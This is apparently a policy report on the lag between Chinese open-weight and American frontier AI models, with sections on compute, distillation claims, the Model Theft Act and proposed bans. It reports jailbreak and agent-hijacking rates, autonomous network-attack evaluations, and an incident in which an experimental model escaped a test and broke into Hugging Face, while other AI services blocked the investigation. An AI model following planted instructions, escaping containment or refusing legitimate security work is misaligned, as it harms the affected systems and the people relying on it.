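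The same evaluation found that, with a common jailbreak, the updated R1 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The announcement came with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's superiors had an interest in the result. But CAISI has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model did the same work for 35% less than V3.1.

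CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released on 24 April, about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

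CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scores ability on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

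The overall score hides large differences between subjects.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
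| CTF-Archive-Diamond | difficult hacking challenges | about 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek had caught up in mathematics, as it had with R1, but it was far behind on tests whose questions no developer could have used in training.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. It puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also used longer simulations of attacks on computer networks. In the one it describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

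The upper end of the British range is too low for V4 Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best model at hacking at the time, so V4 Pro's lag in long attacks must be more than seven months. The institute treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also notes that a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

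### Why the estimates differ

Since several organisations tested GLM-5.2, it shows how much the method matters. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026.

| Measure | Model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
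| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the Artificial Analysis figure, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the American figures. Estimates of the lag for a single model range from two to seven months.

Estimates of the lag vary mostly because they rely on different tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old, though in the text of its paper DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. CAISI's results put the lag at eight months. Developers can train for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that these benchmarks understate the gap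 between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Private tests can instead make Chinese models look worse than they are. The people who run them often use outside companies to host the models, to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the models on cloud servers it controlled. It also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its set-up. Its results still depend on how it tests. CAISI measured R1 at 25% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported, and it acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

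Some figures can be mistaken for the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% is the difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models in June 2026, down from 9% in May. Converting it to months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. Epoch's four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. That is mostly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

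These estimates mostly leave out unreleased models, as does the comparison of R1 with o1. Epoch AI points out that the real lag may therefore be longer.

The evidence doesn't show a clear trend. Before R1, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Since then, Epoch's general estimate of the lag has grown from three months to four, while the British estimate for cybersecurity has shrunk. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* again found a longer lag in cybersecurity, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Barry works at Epoch and used a different index, so the two cyber estimates don't prove that the gap widened over the summer.

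### Developers within eight months

Nine developers were within eight months of the frontier in mid-2026. Meta was well within that limit, since its Muse Spark scored higher in April than the best model of four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was six months behind the frontier on CAISI's measure. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity a month later, in a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index.

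DeepSeek and Alibaba are borderline. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro is exactly at the cut-off. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5's score eight months earlier.

CAISI had noticed this widening of the Chinese field in late 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. It found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and considered the model important mainly because it showed that more Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. If one company had fallen behind or changed its policy, others could have taken its place.

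Small changes in the lag can greatly change the count. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, written after the November 2026 rule on rented chips, suggests that Chinese models could end up nine months behind. All four Chinese developers would then miss the cut-off, leaving only the five American ones. With a one-year cut-off, all nine would still count.

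The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes American companies succeed in keeping others from training on their models' outputs. The measured evidence comes from the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late 2026 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June the best models from the two countries were nine points apart, with Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51. But Artificial Analysis changed its methodology in between, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the gap did not necessarily double.

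### Developers at R1's level

The lowest cut-off is fixed at 142.2, the score Epoch gives the May 2025 version of R1. That version is better than the original, which alarmed investors in January 2025, so a developer that has passed 142.2 has also passed the original. By May 2026 at least nine developers had done so, the same nine as above.

The table follows the main Chinese open models, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

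| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
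| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | not scored |

Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek's score rose by 13 points while its training compute rose by only about 27%. Most of the improvement came from better methods, including the reasoning training that V3 lacked. The other companies soon matched DeepSeek's efficiency, reaching similar scores with similar amounts of compute.

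They did not all use it in the same way. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. From Epoch's estimate and the usual formula, one can work out the amount of training text:

4.8 × 10^24 / (6 × 22 billion) ≈ 36 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained a smaller network than V3 on about two and a half times as much text.

None of these models reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but V4 Pro came within 3% of it, which is less than the margin of error for such estimates. DeepSeek's own count of the compute it used would therefore determine whether it had to notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model. V4 Pro was at a tenth of the American threshold. It used about three times as much compute as V3 had 16 months earlier, whereas doubling every six months would have meant about six times as much.

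The only Chinese model in Epoch's table that appears to exceed the EU threshold, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, is closed. Epoch estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the number speculative.

Other developers matched or came close to R1 on particular tasks. The Allen Institute for AI matched it in competition mathematics with Olmo 3. In June 2025 MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, reported that its M1 model scored 86% on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8%. MiniMax said that renting 512 H800 chips for the three weeks of M1's reinforcement learning cost about $535,000. The same month, the French company Mistral reported 73.6% on the same test for Magistral Medium, which it trained with reinforcement learning on its own base model. Tom's Hardware also counts the phone maker Xiaomi among China's frontier developers.

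Within weeks of R1's release, much smaller teams said they had replicated it, but they reproduced only parts of it. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley applied R1-Zero's method to a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their project, TinyZero, cost less than $30. Their 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check them and start again. TinyZero confirmed that automatic scoring can produce this behaviour, but the model did not become a general reasoner.

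In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning from one of Google's models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about 7 GPU-hours or $14 at DeepSeek's assumed price. They also made the model think for longer by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop. The model solved 57% of AIME 2024, well short of R1.

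Both teams started from models that Alibaba had trained at far greater expense, so neither counts as another organisation that could build R1 from scratch.

R1's level of capability may also be the wrong one for a regulator to watch. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes so far as to claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. The ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help is a level closer to what frontier laws are meant to prevent.

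In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a network-attack test, in one attempt out of ten. Four closed models had done so before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The test network has no defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attacker, so completing it does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days.

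Kimi K3 was still much weaker than the leading models at the hardest part of the work, writing exploits that give full control of a program. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, the strongest models succeeded in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. But in October 2026 Epoch researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

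Once a developer publishes a model at a given level, the number of developers matters less than the number of people who can run it. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and late September 2025. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Compute and money

Few developers lead because computing power and revenue are unevenly distributed. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, having doubled every year since 2022. If it doubled again in 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion would still be about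 300 times as large.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Qian adds that Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and that their researchers have less freedom to try new ideas because chips are scarce. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't help much without the chips to use it.

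The leaders also train with much more compute. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the latter about 50 times V4 Pro's. Both estimates are speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 six months later, with about a ninetieth of the compute if Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is roughly right. Pilz and colleagues predicted this pattern in 2023.

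Amodei had expected the leaders to pull away once they spent heavily on reinforcement learning. They did shift compute to post-training, whose share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited by Qian. Pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Yet the best Chinese models of mid-2026, made by companies with far less money, were still only about four to eight months behind, compared with a little over four months between o1-preview and R1.

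Part of the reason is that developers behind the frontier can build on the leaders' work, which is cheaper than doing it first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not draw on American work. That work includes published research, efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and model outputs that Chinese developers can train on.

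Chip supply may limit developers more in the future. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. If those figures are comparable, a developer would need around 20 of the Huawei chips to replace one R200.

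## Distillation claims and American moves against Chinese open models

Chinese developers stayed within months of the American leaders in 2026 partly by building on the leaders' work. Anyone can read published research, but a company can refuse to sell its model's outputs. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, therefore matters to the assumption that only a few companies can build frontier AI. If followers need the leaders' outputs to keep up, a government that regulates the few leaders could also slow everyone behind them by requiring the leaders to guard their models. The leaders control only their own models if followers can keep up without those outputs.

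Even in the first case, closed developers would have only limited control over who can build frontier AI. A company has to sell its model's answers to earn money, and every answer could help train another model. Other developers can also train on the answers of open models such as R1, so closed developers can at most withhold abilities that no open model has yet.

### The evidence about R1

OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and in April the House Select Committee found this highly likely. In response, DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by other companies' models, but acknowledged that its web data may contain AI-written text.

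DeepSeek's denial is credible with regard to R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek had little of it to copy. R1-Zero also did nearly as well as R1 in mathematics using only reinforcement learning. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, likewise attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, although he wants the United States to punish Chinese companies for copying.

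V3 is harder to judge because outsiders can't tell from the finished model whether DeepSeek collected the AI-written text in its web data on purpose.

The committee also called the distillation unlawful, but training on another model's outputs doesn't by itself establish that. Fedasiuk points out that breaking a user agreement is usually a civil matter, and that American copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs because they have no human author. He thinks trade secret law fits better, and that fraud laws apply when a company gets access by deception. Whether DeepSeek broke the law therefore depends on how it obtained any outputs it used.

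### The claims of 2026

The accusations became more specific in 2026 and spread to other Chinese companies. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's outputs to make an imitation without safety guardrails, and had continued after OpenAI took countermeasures. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times that reported this, also lists Moonshot and MiniMax among the accused companies and says Google and Anthropic had published similar findings about activity on their own services.

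| When | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | not stated |
| By February | Anthropic | Moonshot | more than 3.4 million exchanges, through hundreds of fake accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, through 25,000 fake accounts |
| July | White House | Moonshot | "large scale", with no number |

Fedasiuk gives Anthropic's figure for Moonshot. The figures for Alibaba are in Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

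The White House's claim has the least public support. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who leads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Johnson notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before publication. Nine days later, two House committees repeated the claim more cautiously and said Moonshot "may have operated" a covert platform for distillation. Fable was also new at the time, so its outputs could probably have contributed only to the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

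Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a day before Kratsios that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a developer plants in its model's output, and another model that reproduces the pattern has probably trained on that output. But a watermark doesn't show whether the second model's developer obtained the text by fraud or found it on the web, and the same uncertainty remains about V3.

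In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also warned of large-scale copying by Chinese AI companies, according to Yeni Şafak. Most of the detailed public evidence still comes from the companies that say they are the victims. They can see their customers' accounts, which makes them well placed to detect copying, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. Fedasiuk wants CAISI or a similar independent body to learn to verify such claims before the government imposes sanctions.

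Critics reply that the American companies built their own models from other people's work, mostly without permission or payment. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fedasiuk answers that the authors could at least sue Anthropic in an American court, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay. That is a real difference in legal reach, but it doesn't explain why one kind of unauthorized copying is theft and the other isn't.

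### How much of the progress distillation explains

Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips force it to compete increasingly by illegitimate means. If he is right, Chinese developers depend on American companies and would fall well behind without them. Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. It helps a model begin to reason, he writes, but Chinese companies also do serious research, including Moonshot's work on coordinating many AI agents. He expects stopping illicit distillation to slow Chinese progress but not end it.

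The reported volumes fit his view. DeepSeek needed about 800,000 samples to turn other companies' base models into good reasoners. Anthropic's figure for Moonshot is four times that number, and its figure for Alibaba is 36 times, so either could have supplied a very large set of fine-tuning data. Neither could have replaced pre-training. If every exchange with Alibaba had been as long as DeepSeek's average sample, the total would be:

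28.8 million × 5,355 tokens ≈ 154 billion tokens

That is about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A company that distils still needs the chips and the skill to build a strong base model. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports sanctions, therefore goes too far when it says Chinese companies distil "instead of" training their own models. But distillation can save a developer a lot of experimentation, so it does weaken chip controls somewhat.

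ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about seven months further behind without any American work. Perfect protection against distillation would set them back by less than that, because they could still use published research and proven methods.

Extending the American lead by several months could still be useful. Qian reports that people in Washington told her stricter export controls and anti-distillation measures would make the United States more comfortable slowing its own AI development. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

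### Congress and the Model Theft Act

The House Select Committee on China published a second major report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on 16 April 2026. It covered chips as well as distillation, according to the committee's announcement, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). The committee found that China remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment and lawfully bought many advanced chips, while smugglers supplied restricted ones. The announcement recommends four bills, all of which concern exports or remote access to chips.

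On distillation, the report recommended that Congress have the Commerce Department treat extracting a model's abilities as industrial espionage. It also recommended that the government refer cases for prosecution and consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.

Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced a bill on the subject the day before, with the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, as co-sponsor. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized use of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The queries must also get around the owner's access controls, use false or unauthorized credentials, or break terms of service that prohibit training on the outputs. Officials can infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, including their timing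 relative to another model's development.

The introduced version sets out these steps:

1. Within 180 days, the Secretary of State assesses which foreign organisations have carried out such attacks.
2. The State Department publishes a list of those that did so in the past year.
3. A committee of agencies votes on adding attackers to the Entity List.
4. The President may block attackers' property and prohibit transactions in it.

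The third step covers only attacks after the first assessment, so even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models for V3 or R1, the bill would not require a vote on listing it for that. The President could still impose sanctions, because that power also covers earlier attacks. But R1 would remain available, and it's unclear whether sanctions would affect an American company that runs downloaded weights and has no dealings with DeepSeek.

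Although the bill's sponsors are concerned with China, its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign organisation that attempts an extraction attack. A French start-up that trained on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could therefore end up on the list.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports passing the bill but objects to this use of terms of service because they are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and can prohibit harmless conduct. A company could in effect write part of the government's sanctions policy by editing its terms. Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, explicit protection for open-source development and security research, and an explanation of how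 the government's own AI training fits the bill's standards.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill then seems to have stalled. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. At the start of December, Lau and colleagues named several China bills that might be included in the annual defence act, but these all concerned chips and did not include this bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

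A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. One sponsor, George Whitesides, argued that each month of delay for China is a month to build safeguards. Hansen makes the same argument for the Model Theft Act. But neither bill requires American companies to spend the extra time on safeguards, and neither would stop a Chinese developer from releasing an untested model that it had trained without copying anyone.

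Bessent's July threat of sanctions also did not quickly lead to action. In November, Reuters reported (via Hindustan Times) that American officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

### How much Americans use Chinese models

By then, Washington was also worried about American companies' use of Chinese models. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of the tokens Americans requested there in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, open or closed, handled close to 60% of all users' tokens on OpenRouter, almost three times their share in January. Reuters reports that the three most popular models on the service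 in October were Chinese.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They use the service to compare or switch models, whereas a company that relies on one American model can buy access directly from its developer. OpenRouter's figures may therefore overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. They also omit companies that run Chinese models on their own servers, which understates the share. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the figures don't adequately support Fedasiuk's statement that Chinese open models now account for most AI workloads worldwide.

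A share of tokens is also different from a share of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If Chinese models handled 60% of tokens and the rest cost 30 times as much, the Chinese share of spending would be:

60 / (60 + 40 × 30) ≈ 5%

That is an extreme case, but it explains how Chinese models could dominate the traffic while American companies kept most of the revenue.

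The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Stanford researchers' figures for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of newly fine-tuned models were based on Chinese models. These figures are global, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

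Two House committees got better evidence by questioning companies. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the Homeland Security Committee, began their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They wrote to DoorDash in July.

| Company | Chinese models | Dependence, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | customised Qwen models, handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarizing about 250,000 support cases and calls | most of its AI activity runs on American models |
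| Anysphere | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the base for its Composer 2 programming model | may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk" |
| DoorDash | 25 approved and deployed model families | would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system |

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) details Airbnb's and DoorDash's use, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes Anysphere's plans. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no contracts with Chinese developers and paid them nothing, so spending data would miss this use too.

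Anysphere may find it easier than most companies to stop using Chinese open models, because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August 2026. Airbnb and DoorDash don't have a parent company with a frontier model.

### The November report and the disclosure plan

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published their joint report on 20 November. They found that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy and that no American open model matched them on price and performance. They attributed much of China's apparent progress to American models and described open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The report's twelve recommendations include these proposals:

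- Ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, extending the existing order against DeepSeek, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Start a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and federal customers.
- Set standards for identifying a model's origin, and require a list of the AI components in a product.
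- Create a channel for intelligence about AI threats and an independent board to investigate serious incidents.
- Take stronger action against distillation, and examine American companies' sales of training data to Chinese developers.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. Chinese models have spread in a similar way, but they should usually be easier to remove, because a company can replace a model without replacing physical equipment. DoorDash estimated six months for one model, which is inconvenient but well short of years. A Chinese developer can't switch off weights that a company has already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones, and its users would then have to find another supplier or fall behind.

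The evidence on security was weaker. The committees warned that Chinese models might behave dangerously in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have hidden flaws. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files it downloads. Yeni Şafak notes that the report did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or data leak because of a Chinese model. However, a hidden flaw might not have caused any harm yet. CAISI had also found in tests that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones.

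The report recommends that the government get better at finding vulnerabilities in foreign models. This is the proposal closest to safety testing, but American officials would test a model after a Chinese company had released it, and the reported recommendations would not require the company to test it first. The bans would affect which models Americans use, and the measures against distillation would change how Chinese companies get their training data.

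The programme for American open models could also increase the number of developers near the frontier. The committees want its participants to have "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which Uren reads as a framework for domestic distillation. Under such a framework, American companies could legally distil frontier models, which the committees want to stop Chinese companies from doing by fraud. The developers of the new models would be subject to American law, though.

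According to Reuters, the Treasury Department and the White House's science office had discussed a less forceful measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed the idea. Airbnb responded that it used only a limited number of Chinese models, through approved American service providers that keep its data separate. The Chinese Embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology.

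Disclosure would fill some of the gaps in the usage data. But officials also hoped that embarrassment would discourage companies from using Chinese models. Disclosing only that a company uses a Chinese model would not show whether it runs the model securely in the United States or sends customers' data to China. The government might have to disclose its own use first, since Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

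### Whether to ban Chinese open models

None of these proposals would have banned private use in general, but some policymakers were considering measures that could have that effect. An Atlantic Council article by JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues against such measures. He asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a start-up's improved version, or to a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Anysphere's Composer 2 is an example of the second case. A ban would be easy to avoid if it exempted derivatives, but if it covered them, officials would have to check whether a great many American products were built on Chinese models.

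Companies that depend on open models objected mainly to the cost. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that a ban on Chinese models would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes users of American and European models, so it overstates how many a ban would affect. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed a letter saying that open models strengthen competition. All three also have an interest, since they sell hardware or cloud services to people who run such models.

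An incident at Hugging Face that month gave opponents of a ban a better argument. An experimental OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with AI models offered through other companies' services, the models blocked the work. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, which a ban would have prevented.

Supporters of restrictions worry about hidden flaws in the weights, misuse by criminals, and Chinese influence over software that Americans rely on. A ban could reduce the risks from hidden flaws and Chinese influence, but it would do little about criminal misuse, because criminals would not obey it and could get the weights abroad. Schnapper-Casteras prefers to prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, restrict access to chips, and let the government decline to buy particular products. Representative Ro Khanna,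 the Select Committee's senior Democrat, also wants the United States to compete with open models of its own. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, when Moolenaar and Garbarino will lose their chairmanships.

American developers have had little reason to publish their best models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation requirement would apply only to American companies that accepted the deal.

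## What rules on domestic developers achieve when foreign models are open

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would create a domestic-only regime, meaning rules that place duties on whoever trains a model but in effect bind only domestic developers. The American state laws passed since R1 work much the same way in practice, although none exempts foreign companies.

### How rules come to bind only domestic developers

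A regime can end up domestic-only for three reasons.

- Its text leaves foreigners out. The White House's vetting plan of 2026 covers only American developers.
- Its thresholds miss them. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about a tenth of that.
- It covers them, but nobody can enforce it. Berlin's data protection commissioner found DeepSeek in breach of European law but did not fine it, because she could not have enforced the penalty in China.

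Solving one of these problems can expose another. To cover R1, California would have to lower its threshold more than twentyfold, which would bring many more American companies under the law. DeepSeek would then have duties in California, but the state's attorney general would be no better placed to enforce them than the commissioner in Berlin was.

### The argument that domestic rules are pointless

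Critics of AI regulation had long complained that it was burdensome. R1 gave them a reason to argue that it also had no benefit. The full argument has four premises.

1. Foreign developers soon reach any capability that the rules are meant to control.
2. They publish it in open-weight models, without safeguards that hold.
3. People who want to do harm will use those models, so duties on American developers don't reduce the risk.
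4. The duties still cost American developers time and money, which helps their foreign competitors.

In the political debate, people mostly used the premise about cost. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his priorities as keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. Adamson and Madhani's *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025) reports his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Vance did not argue that Chinese models had made American safety rules useless.

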